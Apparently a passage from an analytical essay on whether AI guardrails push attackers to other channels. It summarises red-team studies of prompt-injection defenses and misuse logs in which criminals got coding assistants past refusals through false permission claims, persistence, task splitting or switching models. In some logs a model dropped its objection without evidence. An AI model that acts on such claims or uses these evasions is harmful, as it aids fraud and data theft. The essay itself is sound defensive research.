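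The number of attacks can rise while the risk per use falls. Neither team measured how many web pages AI systems visited, but if visits rose by 50% from November to February, malicious injections per visit would have fallen by 12% (1.32 / 1.5 = 0.88).

Displacement may still explain some of the injections by website operators. For decades, operators have used a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to stay away from parts of a site. Khodayari and colleagues cite research showing that AI agents don't consistently obey it, which gives operators a reason to try hidden commands instead. These operators would be defending their content, but like the spammers who switched to pictures, they would be changing methods because the old one no longer worked well.

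The spread of AI systems that read the web explains the growth better than guardrails do. Evidence of displacement would have to show that attackers started planting injections after a guardrail blocked them in another channel, and neither study tracked individual attackers.

### What criminals typed

Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex keep logs of what their users type. Some criminals accidentally exposed these logs, and Cisco Talos published an analysis of a large collection of them in August 2026. Unlike votes or web pages, the logs show step by step how individual attackers deal with guardrails.

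The guardrails gave little protection against the simple tricks that Cisco Talos found. In many cases, criminals claimed to own the equipment or to have permission, and the model complied. Others described their work as a security competition or a paid search for vulnerabilities, or split a task into parts that each looked harmless.

One log came from a bulk mailer using AI to check which of tens of millions of old email addresses still worked. The model at first objected that the recipients had never signed up, and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". The mailer then claimed that the addresses belonged to former users of the mailer's own website. The model accepted this without evidence and dropped its objection, although the file names suggested that the addresses belonged to other companies' customers.

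One attacker was building a tool to flood targets with traffic from nearly 2,000 hijacked Android TVs. The model began to refuse only after it had written the basic tool, and the attacker kept arguing with it. A novice looking for vulnerabilities to report for money responded to refusals by repeating that the work was legitimate, which sometimes got the model to comply.

A Spanish-speaking attacker set up an AI agent to find weaknesses in small applications that run inside the messaging service Telegram, some of which handle cryptocurrency. The agent's original model refused, and the attacker spent a lot of time trying to persuade it before switching to an unrestricted model, which did the work quickly. In at least one case, the agent went on to copy a database with records of more than 1,300 users. The refusal and the switch appear in the same record, which makes this a case of displacement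 by an identifiable attacker.

One case can't show how common switching is. The collection includes only criminals who were careless with their files, and Cisco Talos did not report how many were refused or what share of those switched. The collection would also tend to miss people who gave up, since someone who quits after one refusal leaves a short log of little interest to a researcher. Cisco sells security products, so it has a commercial reason to emphasize the weakness of other companies' guardrails, although the logs contain many examples of that weakness.

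Most of these attackers did not need to look for another channel, because a simple claim worked in the one they were using. This fits the finding by Allodi and colleagues that attackers keep an old exploit as long as it brings results. They might still switch channels if the guardrail improved. The Spanish-speaking attacker also tried persuasion first and switched only when it failed.

Some attackers planned around guardrails from the start. The operators of a hacking system called Hephaestus divided each attack among more than a dozen AI agents, so no agent received a request that looked like a complete attack, and they described the tasks in neutral language. Cisco Talos found little or no sign that any model refused. Account monitoring is more likely to detect an attack split up this way than a classifier that checks one request at a time.

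Another group, a Russian-speaking fraud operation, saved a claim of authorization in the model's memory so that it would apply to every future session. Stored memory is a different channel from the prompt, but the group may have chosen it to avoid repeating the claim each session rather than to get around a stricter guardrail.

### A year of banned accounts

AI companies have better records of attacks than outsiders do because they can see the attempts their guardrails stop. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It classified 13,873 observed actions using ATT&CK, a catalog of attackers' methods.

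The mix of attack methods changed little over the year. The median account used AI for 16 methods in both halves of the year. Developing malware and other tools became 12% less common and phishing 8.6% less common, while searching for accounts on a victim's network became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as at least a medium risk rose much more, from about 33% to 56%.

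These are changes in what attackers wanted from the model, not in how they got past its guardrails. If Anthropic's guardrails against malware had improved, some people might have taken that work to another model, which could explain the 12% fall. But attackers might also have started using AI for later stages of an attack because the models had become better at them. Guru and colleagues lean toward thinking that AI is making such work easier, but concede that better detection may have contributed to the rise in risk.

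The accounts are also not a random sample. Guru and colleagues chose those with enough detail to classify, and the data includes only people Anthropic caught. An attacker who left for an unrestricted model after one refusal would probably not be among the 832.

Anthropic has since introduced safeguards on its most capable models that block prohibited hacking requests as they arrive. Repeating the analysis on accounts from before and after that change would be more informative than comparing two halves of a year, especially if other companies published comparable figures.

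### Another model as another channel

An attacker who only wants a piece of code or a scam letter can try any capable model, and no single company can close all of these channels.

Whether switching is worthwhile depends on how often each model complies and how capable it is:

chance of success = chance that the model complies × chance that it can do the task

Suppose a company's model can do 80% of the tasks that attackers want, and a freely available model without guardrails can do 50%. An attacker does better with the free model once the company's model complies less than 62.5% of the time, because 62.5% × 80% = 50%. If the free model improves and can do 70% of the tasks, that threshold rises to 87.5%. As free models improve, a guardrail that blocks only a small share of requests can give attackers a reason to switch.

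A guardrail can reduce harm even if every attacker switches to another model. If a company's model refuses all 100 attempts and the attackers take them to a free model that can do 50%, then 50 succeed instead of the 80 that would have succeeded without the guardrail. The company would record 100 attacks stopped, but the guardrail would have prevented only 30. If the free model could do 70%, the guardrail would have prevented 10.

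The gap between restricted and unrestricted models therefore matters, and it appears to be small for much of the work that hackers do. Lawfare describes an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a freely available Chinese model released about two months after Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and about six weeks after OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Kimi was competitive with both on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. So guardrails on the leading models should help most against attackers who need the hardest tasks done, and may do almost nothing to stop someone from producing a scam letter.

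Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground markets sell jailbroken models, custom models and AI-powered hacking services, so attackers don't have to run a model themselves. A seller can spend weeks getting around a guardrail, then offer the result to people who could never have done it. This removes much of the one-time switching cost that, in the economic model, keeps amateurs from changing channels.

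Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) pointed to the same supply in a November 2026 post titled *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. According to Martin, the agency attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Security professionals originally developed the software to test their clients' defenses. The resellers provide unauthorized access to companies' models through the interfaces that programmers use.

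The NCSC attributes the attackers' use of open models to cost, so its explanation doesn't show that guardrails drove them there. A criminal might choose an open model because it is cheap, or because no company keeps a record of the conversation. The decline of image spam was hard to explain for the same reason, since plain text was cheap. If attackers choose open models mainly for the price, weakening the guardrails on commercial models would not bring them back.

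There is also evidence that many attackers still use models with guardrails. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* says that the hackers in the Cisco Talos collection used mostly closed models, which run on a company's servers. Cisco Talos studied logs from tools built mainly around closed models, so the collection overrepresents them. Still, criminals who could have used an unrestricted model were choosing restricted ones in 2026, presumably because the restricted ones were more capable and easy to persuade. Stricter guardrails would make these models harder to persuade but would not remove their advantage in capability.

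Some of the hackers appeared to be using stolen company accounts and access keys, and resold access may work in a similar way. An attacker using someone else's account still faces the model's safety training and classifiers but avoids much of the account monitoring, because suspicious requests are mixed with an innocent company's work and a ban would hit the account's real owner. The AI company can do more about this channel than about downloaded models, because it can look for sudden changes in how a customer uses an account and cancel a stolen key within minutes of discovering the theft.

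## How defenses fare when the tester adapts to them

Most of the criminals in the Cisco Talos logs got what they wanted with a simple claim, so the logs provide little evidence of what they could have done if that had failed. Researchers study this by attacking defenses themselves, which lets them measure what an attacker could do, whether or not anyone is doing it yet.

### Why static tests overstate protection

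A static test uses attacks fixed before the defense was built or deployed, often taken from a public collection. It takes little effort to run, and other researchers can repeat it exactly. But developers can train on the same collections, so a low success rate may only mean that the defense recognizes those particular attacks.

In an adaptive test, the tester knows how the defense works, sees how the system responds to each attempt, and can revise the attack and try again, sometimes hundreds of times.

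The extra attempts change what the attack success rate means. A static test usually gives each attack one try at each target, while an adaptive test counts a target as beaten if any attempt works. As in the earlier jailbreak calculation, many attempts with a small chance of success will probably produce at least one that works, even if the tester learns nothing from them. Part of the difference between static and adaptive results therefore comes from the number of attempts, and the rest comes from knowledge and feedback.

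### Twelve defenses under attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For most of the defenses, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

The team used four kinds of attacker, all of which wrote candidate attacks, scored them, and revised the best. The first used the model's internal calculations to work out which changes to the text would help. The second was a language model that the team trained by rewarding it for successful attacks. The third was a search program that had a language model rewrite the most promising attempts, with up to 800 tries per target. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes.

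The table shows results for the search program on indirect prompt injections in a standard set of simulated office tasks. The static attack was one well-known template.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
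| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (classifier) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (classifier) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (classifier) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (compares two runs of the agent) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

With no added defense, GPT-5 Mini resisted the static attack every time, so a developer who tested an ineffective defense on this model with that attack could have reported a perfect score. The search program succeeded against the same undefended model in 75% of cases.

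The other five defenses did no better. Attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore hidden instructions, had a reported success rate of 2%, which rose to 96% when the attacker adapted to the defense. Attacks on three more defenses succeeded at least 96% of the time. The last, Data Sentinel, failed to stop the attacker from replacing the user's task with another.

Some of the defenses did make attacks harder. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, successful searches took a median of 13 tries against the undefended model and 46 against PIGuard. But PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%, a drop that few companies would accept.

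Describing the defense to the search program raised its success rate against MELON on another model from 76% to 95%, so feedback and repeated attempts alone were enough for most of its successes.

### What human testers added

In the contest, people wrote hidden instructions and watched how the agent reacted. The organizers concealed which model it was and did not say that a defense might be present. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the search program also attempted, while the program succeeded in 69% of them.

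That comparison favors the humans, because many people attempted each scenario and the program had only one run. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the program. Nasr and colleagues still recommend human testers, since a person with a new idea may break a defense that survives an automated search.

Most submissions failed. For one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. On other models and defenses, the success rate per submission was sometimes higher when the defense was present, perhaps because different people took part or tried harder. MELON may still have discouraged impatient attackers, even though it did not stop any determined group. The team similarly concluded that classifiers remain useful against unsophisticated attacks.

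### How large the gap is

A later paper, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang et al., 2026), compared static and adaptive attacks against seven existing defenses on two small models. On one of the models, Qwen3-4B, the most successful static attack against each defense succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, while the most successful adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. Static attacks had low success rates against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, but adaptive attacks on this group succeeded up to 50% of the time.

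These figures probably exaggerate the gap. The static tests covered 420 cases, but the adaptive tests covered only 40, which the researchers chose because the undefended model was vulnerable in them. Averages over all the attacks give a fairer comparison, because the undefended model did about equally badly in both tests.

| Defense on Qwen3-4B | Average success, static attacks | Average success, adaptive attacks |
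|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 28.3% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 17.1% | 16.3% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| RETA, the researchers' own defense | 2.9% | 2.9% |

The gap between static and adaptive results is largest for the defenses that did best in the static test. Among the existing defenses, PIGuard had the lowest attack success rate in the static test but the highest in the adaptive test, where it did slightly worse than no defense. Someone who chose PIGuard over Prompt Sandwiching based on static results would have had less protection against an adaptive attacker.

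The researchers also found a form of displacement in training. They had an attacking model generate new attacks and trained a defended model on the successful ones. The attacking model kept repeating two templates because they worked. After training, the defended model resisted the attacks it had seen, but attacks of an unfamiliar kind succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%. Training on whatever succeeds most often has much the same weakness as frequency-based ranking.

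RETA is designed to avoid this by rewarding the attacking model for variety as well as success. It also trains the defended model to check, before each action, whether the action follows from the user's request. The search attack that Nasr and colleagues used succeeded in 20 of 40 cases against a model trained only on static attacks, in 7 against one trained on the varied attacks, and in 3 against one trained with the full method.

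### Defenses that held up better

AttriGuard, another defense, examines the agent's actions instead of looking for suspicious text. When the agent proposes an action, AttriGuard reruns that step with the outside material rewritten so that commands become plain statements. If the agent no longer proposes the action, instructions hidden in that material probably caused it, and AttriGuard blocks it.

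He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, report that no static attack succeeded against their defense. An adaptive attacker who knew the defense succeeded 6.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% of the time against other defenses that had done well in static tests. AttriGuard roughly doubles the text the model has to process, and the researchers say they can't prove it is secure. They also left out cases in which the user tells the agent to do whatever a document says, because the attacker then only needs to edit the document.

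So a defense can avoid a large gap between its static and adaptive results. RETA and AttriGuard probably do better because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly but can't change what the user asked for. This gives the two defenses no obvious advantage against jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker.

The developers of both defenses tested their own work, as did the developers whose near-zero attack success rates Nasr and colleagues overturned. The newer results deserve more trust because the tests included versions of that team's search attack. But an adaptive test only gives a lower bound on what attackers can achieve, and a better tester may raise it.

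### An attacker with a short menu

Adaptation sometimes helps an attacker only a little. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) analyzed records of attacks hidden in files that give an agent new skills, covering five models and six attack templates. The simulated attacker could only choose one of these templates, not write new attacks. It used half of the records to make its choice, and the researchers measured its success on the other half.

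| Attacker | Average success |
|---|---|
| Always uses the standard template | 70.3% |
| Chooses one template for all five models | 70.2% |
| Knows the model and chooses a template for it | 80.6% |

An attacker who had to use one template for every model gained nothing, because the standard template was already the most successful. Knowing the model seemed to add about 10 points, but the two groups of attacks had run under different conditions. When Bhatti and Vaddina compared more similar runs, the gain shrank to 3.75 points in one comparison and 1.31 in another, and the uncertainty range included zero.

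The evidence was stronger for an effect on whether the model noticed the attack. With a template chosen for GPT-5.4, the model showed signs of recognizing the attack in 3.0% of runs instead of 22.6%. A defense that relies on the model to raise an alarm would have missed most of the attacks it would otherwise have caught, though this does not show that more attacks would have succeeded.

Tailoring an attack to one model can backfire if another model handles the task. Bhatti and Vaddina used the records to estimate the harm if a second model took over whenever the first raised no alarm. Tailoring attacks to the first model reduced the estimated harm by 5 to 11 points, because one possible second model resisted every template except the standard one. With that model excluded, tailoring increased the estimated harm by 2 to 9 points.

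These gains were probably smaller than those in the other experiments because the attacker could only choose from a short menu, not write new attacks. A criminal who copies templates from a forum is in a similar position. Someone who plants instructions on a web page often doesn't know which model will read them, so they have to choose one attack for every model. A user attempting a jailbreak knows the model and can keep rewriting the attack.

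### Patching after each success

Defenders can adapt too. In rapid patching, a company updates its guardrails within hours or days of finding an attack that got through. One example is Rapid Response, the retraining method that researchers poisoned.

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) tested a version that does not retrain the model. After each conversation, a second call to the same model judges whether the attack succeeded. If so, the system writes a general rule against that kind of attack and shows the relevant rules to the model in later conversations.

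Ordinary guardrails did badly against the adaptive jailbreaks in this study. On the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, the classifier Llama Guard 3 cut the success rate of plainly worded harmful requests from 26% to 3%. But an automated attacker that kept revising its requests succeeded 97.9% of the time with the classifier and 98% without it. The self-updating defense reduced this to 17.8%. The benefit was smaller on Kimi K3, which was already harder to attack, where the success rate fell from 19.4% to 10.4%.

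Another experiment used a series of adaptive attacks on the model GLM 5.2 to measure how much of a defense's benefit came from continued updates. Over the whole series, 23.4% of attacks succeeded with no defense, 13.4% when the system stopped learning after the first 100 targets, and 9.4% when it kept learning. The rules it had written by the 100th target therefore accounted for 10 points of the 14-point improvement, and later updates accounted for the other 4.

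Patching also makes attackers work longer. In a series of 100 targets, the automated attacker beat 98 when they were undefended, with a median of 3 rounds of revision. Against the self-updating defense, it beat 10, with a median of 11.5 rounds. Several of those successes came at the start, before the system had learned any rules, so patching can't protect the first victims. Le and colleagues also expect patching to be less effective against attacks that differ greatly from earlier ones, as attacks through a new channel would.

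### Counting the attacker's time

If almost every defense fails eventually, a company needs to know how long it takes an attacker to get what they need. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a company could measure this. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated limit. The one in this paper is for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm.

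The company has experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the steps of a dangerous project. It then pays skilled testers to get useful answers and records how many hours they spend on each answer. Testers can word the requests however they like, use other AI models and buy jailbreaks from criminals. The company separately measures how long it takes to replace a banned account and adds that time to the total.

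The calculation combines the time spent on the project with the time spent getting past the guardrails:

total time = requests needed / requests used per day + time spent evading guardrails

Suppose a project needs 90 answers and a novice can use 3 a day, so it takes 30 days without guardrails. If evading the guardrails adds 60 days, the project takes 90 days. Suppose also that 20 people start such a project each year, half of them would persist for 30 days, a tenth would persist for 90 days, and a tenth of those who finish succeed.

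successes a year without guardrails = 20 × 50% × 10% = 1

successes a year with guardrails = 20 × 10% × 10% = 0.2

If 0.1 successes a year would have happened without the assistant, the assistant adds 0.1 a year instead of 0.9. The company multiplies the number of added successes by the expected harm of a success and compares the result with its limit.

Measuring time has an advantage over counting blocked attacks because a tester who is free to use any route will look for the quickest. A strong guardrail on plain text therefore doesn't improve the result much if images remain undefended. In this way, the test includes some of the reasoning behind response-based ranking. But the calculation assumes that novices keep making the same requests to the same assistant and only take longer. It doesn't account for people who give up and get the answers from another company's model.

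The hypothetical company patches its guardrails every 24 hours, which makes them awkward to test. A tester who finds a jailbreak could use it on all the test requests in an afternoon, while a real novice might benefit from only three answers before the next patch. During the test, the company therefore patches after every three successful requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. It can also give variations of each jailbreak to several testers to see how well the patch works.

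Testing continues after release. If the estimated risk is heading above its limit, the company has one month to respond, by restricting access if necessary. In one simulation, someone publishes a jailbreak that works on any question, and the risk takes three months to cross the limit because dangerous projects take so long. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month figure arbitrary and the model's inputs highly uncertain. Their argument also covers only novices with less than $30,000, so it offers little evidence about organized groups.

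### From the laboratory to real attackers

A success rate of 90% in an adaptive test shows that attacks through a channel can work, but not how many attackers will use it. Spammers, for example, didn't use some effective attacks on Bayesian filters because other methods paid better. Adaptive tests are more useful for estimating how well attackers could do if they moved to a channel, which a company needs to know when it decides which channels to guard.

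Real attackers also lack some of the testers' advantages. He, Zhu and colleagues consider their all-knowing attacker unlikely in practice, since someone who hides instructions in an email normally can't see the victim's task or the agent's response. An attacker could partly make up for this by practicing on a personal account with the same product. Practicing on a different model seems to work less well. Bhatti and Vaddina cite research in which attacks developed on freely available models succeeded less than 2% of the time against three of four leading models.

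Account monitoring can interrupt an attacker who needs many attempts, but it has to work quickly. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the median successful search took between 13 and 110 attempts, depending on the model and defense. A program can make that many attempts in an afternoon, and running it takes little skill once someone has written it.

If a tester who adapts to a guardrail can beat it, how much that should worry a company depends on the harm the guardrail is meant to prevent. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a model and the guardrail stops all but the 10 most capable. If each success is a scam that costs its victims $10,000, the guardrail has reduced the losses from $10 million to $100,000, so it has worked well even though it can be beaten. If each success could kill thousands of people, 10 successes are far too many.

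One capable attacker is enough when a single success does severe harm and the defender has no time to react. An agent that controls a company's bank account or its only copy of a database can do irreversible damage with one action. Clymer and colleagues say their kind of safety case is hard to make when a few requests are enough or the harm comes quickly. Building a weapon may take months of help from a model, which gives the model's developer time to notice and patch jailbreaks, but an attacker who keeps finding new ones could still finish.

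One capable attacker can also be enough for lesser harms if they publish a method others can copy. The 990 people the guardrail had stopped could then use it until the company issued a patch.

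## How to measure whether attacks have moved

People who disagree about displacement often rely on the same kind of evidence, counts of attacks before and after a defense. But a company can only count the attacks it notices:

recorded attacks = actual attacks × share of attacks detected

Suppose 3,000 attacks reach an AI model in a month, 2,000 as text and 1,000 as images, and the company's detectors catch a much larger share of the text attacks.

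| Channel | Actual attacks | Share detected | Recorded attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 2,000 | 95% | 1,900 |
| Images | 1,000 | 4% | 40 |

Images account for a third of all attacks, and 960 of the 1,060 that the company missed, but only 2% of those it recorded. If the company improves its image detector to catch 40% of image attacks, it will record 400 a month instead of 40. If it also added a text guardrail that month, the tenfold rise would look like displacement, even though no attacker had changed channel.

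### What attack records leave out

Detectors mostly find attacks like the ones their developers already knew about. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. Every model did substantially worse on the new prompts, possibly because some of the public ones had been in its training data. Google's search for web pages with hidden instructions had a similar limit because it started from known phrases. Attack counts are therefore least reliable for new methods, which matter most for measuring whether attacks have moved.

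Anthropic has measured some of these gaps on real traffic. *Clio* (2024) describes a system that groups similar conversations with the company's Claude models. The researchers had a language model rate how concerning a random sample of conversations were, from 1 to 5, and compared the ratings with the verdicts of Anthropic's safety classifiers. The ratings and verdicts generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 across groups of conversations. But the classifiers flagged 60% of conversations in a group asking for extremely sexual and violent novels, and only 31% in a group asking for unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. If these two groups had been the same size, a count of flags would have made the requests for novels look almost twice as common. The classifiers also often missed translations of sexually explicit material.

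Flag counts also change when a company changes its defenses. Anthropic's earlier classifiers refused 0.38% of exchanges in real traffic, while the newer system described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) flagged 0.05%. The lower rate is an improvement, since the new system was meant partly to reduce false alarms. But anyone who treated flags as a count of attacks would conclude that attacks had fallen by 87%, even if attackers' behavior had not changed.

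A company can record more attackers because it starts looking harder. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic used their analysis of 832 banned accounts to update its classifiers to catch the highest-risk attackers. Next year's records may therefore contain more of these attackers even if their true number stays the same.

Successful attacks are the least likely to be recorded, because a classifier that misses an attack usually doesn't log it. Suppose a model receives 1,000 crude attacks, of which its classifier catches 95%, and 100 skilled ones, of which it catches 10%. The company records 950 crude attacks and 10 skilled ones, while 50 crude and 90 skilled ones get past the classifier. Skilled attacks are 1% of those recorded but 64% of those missed. Some attacks that get past the classifier may still fail, since the model itself can refuse.

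Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, that had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware. If they did, the agents rebuilt the malware until it was undetected, then prepared it for use. A count based on those products' detections would mostly have covered versions the group had stopped using. Anthropic could see more because the group was using Claude. But Anthropic's published cases can't replace a count, because it chose the most notable and novel ones.

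Attackers who leave for another service disappear from the original service's records. The security expert Bruce Schneier predicted in June 2025 that attackers would run models on their own computers within a year, where AI companies couldn't see them. He therefore called the companies' reports a "brief window" in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (Schneier, 2025). The prediction was at least partly wrong, because Anthropic was still finding state-backed groups and criminals among its users in August 2026, but its records can't show how many others had left.

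Some attackers move only part of their work to other models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company was increasingly banning people who seemed to use several models. One likely Russian influence operation used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently intended for other companies' video models. If such a user takes only the refused requests elsewhere, their behavior will appear to the original company to have improved.

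### The weighted displacement quotient

*Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention* (Bowers and Johnson, 2003) introduced the weighted displacement quotient, a simple way to compare a fall in crime in one area with a rise nearby, and applied it to burglary. The quotient uses crime counts from three areas, before and after a defense is introduced: the protected area (A), a neighboring area to which crime might move (B), and a comparison area that the defense should not affect (C).

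quotient = (B after / C after − B before / C before) / (A after / C after − A before / C before)

Dividing by the comparison area's count allows for general trends, such as a rise in burglary across the whole city.

The same calculation works for guardrails. Suppose attacks in a guarded channel fall from 700 to 300 a month, attacks in a similar unguarded channel rise from 100 to 220, and a comparison series stays at 1,000.

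change in the neighboring channel = 220/1,000 − 100/1,000 = 0.12

change in the guarded channel = 300/1,000 − 700/1,000 = −0.40

quotient = 0.12 / −0.40 = −0.30

The neighboring channel gained 120 attacks while the guarded one lost 400, so 30% of the fall reappeared next door.

Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing*, explains how to read other values:

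| Quotient | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | Attacks next door fell by more than attacks in the guarded channel |
| Between 0 and 1 | Attacks next door also fell, but by less (diffusion of benefits) |
| Between −1 and 0 | Some attacks moved, but fewer than the guardrail removed |
| Below −1 | The rise next door was larger than the fall in the guarded channel |

A value below −1 means that displacement "eclipsed or erased" the benefit, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix C*. These readings apply only if attacks in the guarded channel fell relative to the comparison series. If they rose, the denominator becomes positive and the signs reverse, so a rise in both channels would look like diffusion.

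The choice of comparison series can change the result considerably. An AI company might use attempts at an unrelated kind of misuse, which should grow as the service gains users but shouldn't be affected by the guardrail. If that series had risen from 1,000 to 1,250, the quotient would be −0.17, because ordinary growth would explain some of the rise in neighboring channels.

The quotient can understate displacement if some of the blocked attacks move into the comparison series. Suppose another 100 had done so, raising the series to 1,100. Then 220 of the 400 missing attacks would have moved, or 55%, but the quotient would be −0.23, which is closer to zero even though more attacks had moved.

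It is also difficult to choose which neighboring channels to check for displaced attacks. Cahill studied crime around five public housing sites in Milwaukee and Washington during their redevelopment, using rings extending 1,000 and 2,000 feet from each site. The results were mixed in Milwaukee, but in Washington they consistently indicated that the benefits had spread to the surrounding areas. Attack channels aren't separated by physical distance, but the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing expects offenders to prefer targets and methods similar to the ones they know. For a user whose typed jailbreak stops working, a longer conversation or another chatbot is probably a closer neighbor than a poisoned web page.

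Poor detection is a bigger problem for AI companies. Suppose the detector in the example catches every attack in the guarded channel but only a quarter of those in the neighboring channel. Attacks in the neighboring channel then actually rose from 400 to 880, and the quotient is −1.2 instead of −0.30. The company would believe that its guardrail had reduced attacks when total attacks had risen.

Small counts make the quotient unreliable even with perfect detection. With a tenth as many attacks, the guarded channel would fall from 70 to 30 and the neighboring one would rise from 10 to 22, so the quotient would again be −0.30. But chance alone could easily change the neighboring count by 6 and would occasionally change it by 12. Attacks also tend to come in campaigns, which makes large random changes more common.

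Cahill warns that the quotient can show that displacement may have occurred, but not its absolute size. It also doesn't show who moved. The extra 120 attacks could come from newcomers, or from a few people who need many attempts to learn an unfamiliar method.

### A study that could settle the dispute

A company could get much better evidence by dividing its accounts into groups at random and turning the guardrail on for one more group every two weeks. Attackers in the groups that don't have it yet would show what the others would probably have done without it. A new jailbreak in the news, a seasonal rise in scams or the natural decline of a technique should affect all the groups, so the company wouldn't mistake it for an effect of the guardrail.

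The company should run the new classifier on every group from the start, but let it block attacks only in the groups that have reached their starting date. In the other groups it would run in "shadow" mode, recording its results without acting on them. If the classifier ran only where it blocks attacks, those groups would have a better detector as well as a better defense, and the company couldn't tell the two effects apart.

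Random assignment has to keep related accounts together. If an attacker has one account in a guarded group and another in the comparison group, the attacker may switch to the second when the guardrail blocks the first, which would look like extra attacks in the comparison group. Anthropic has found clusters of accounts using an identical complex prompt, so a company can detect some of these links. An attacker in a guarded group might also publish a workaround that people in every group adopt, making displacement look smaller than it is.

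People would also have to review a random sample of unflagged traffic in every channel to estimate how many attacks the classifier misses. This takes a lot of work when attacks are rare. If 1 in 1,000 image exchanges is an attack, reviewers must review about 100,000 to find 100, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. At a minute each, that takes almost 1,700 hours. If only 1 in 100,000 is an attack, the same estimate would take almost 170,000 hours.

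A language model could reduce the work by picking out suspicious exchanges for review, but reviewers would still need to read some of the rest. Suppose the model sorts a million unflagged exchanges into 10,000 suspicious ones and 990,000 others. Reviewers read 2,000 from each group and find 200 attacks in the suspicious sample and 1 in the other.

estimated attacks = 10,000 × 200/2,000 + 990,000 × 1/2,000 = 1,000 + 495 = 1,495

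One conversation accounts for a third of the estimate, so the company should review many more of the exchanges that seemed harmless. If it skipped them, it would again be counting only what a detector flags.

The researchers should also publish their list of channels before the rollout. If they checked 20 channels afterwards, each with a 5% chance of showing a false rise, the chance of at least one false rise would be 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). They could include a category for unlisted channels, since attackers may find one that nobody expected.

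Finally, the companies would have to share enough data to follow attackers between services. Suppose they did, and compared equal groups of accounts with and without the guardrail. The two views predict roughly the following numbers of attempts, which are invented for illustration:

| Where the attempts occur | No guardrail yet | Guardrail, if most attackers move | Guardrail, if most keep to familiar methods |
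|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded channel | 700 | 100 | 300 |
| Other channels on the same service | 100 | 400 | 120 |
| Other companies' services | 50 | 250 | 70 |
| Displaced share | | 83% | 10% |

In the third column, 500 of the 600 attempts missing from the guarded channel reappear in other channels. In the last column, only 40 of 400 do, and most of the original attempts either stop or continue in the guarded channel. If benefits diffused to the other channels, attempts there would fall below 100.

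The researchers should count attackers as well as attempts, and measure how much harm each attempt could do, in case most attackers quit but the few most dangerous ones move. They should also measure the success rate of attackers who are new to a channel, because in the earlier example with four channels, that rate determined whether a company should guard emails or code.

The rollout would have to last long enough for attackers to adapt, because the study has no comparison group once the last group has the guardrail. A six-week rollout could miss attackers who take three months to learn a new method. In Milwaukee, Cahill found that the effects of redevelopment on crime grew over time.

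A company could not reasonably delay a finished guardrail that blocks help with biological weapons to run an experiment. It could more easily justify delaying one against spam or minor fraud, especially if it already releases new software gradually. But the results might not apply to the most serious misuse, because people attempting it may be more determined than spammers.

### What companies have tried, and what stands in the way

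AI companies have already done parts of this study. Cunningham and colleagues ran their new classifier in shadow mode on real traffic and found that it would flag only 0.05% of exchanges. They did this to check for false alarms and measure the cost of running the system, not to see whether attackers changed channels. Their evidence about attacks came from more than 1,700 hours of work by hired testers.

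*Clio* came closest to a random review of unflagged traffic. Its main weakness for this purpose is that the researchers treated a language model's ratings as the correct answers. If that model and the classifiers missed the same attacks, the comparison would not reveal them. According to *Clio*, the system also isn't useful for rare behavior, such as a single case of extreme misuse, because it finds patterns across many conversations.

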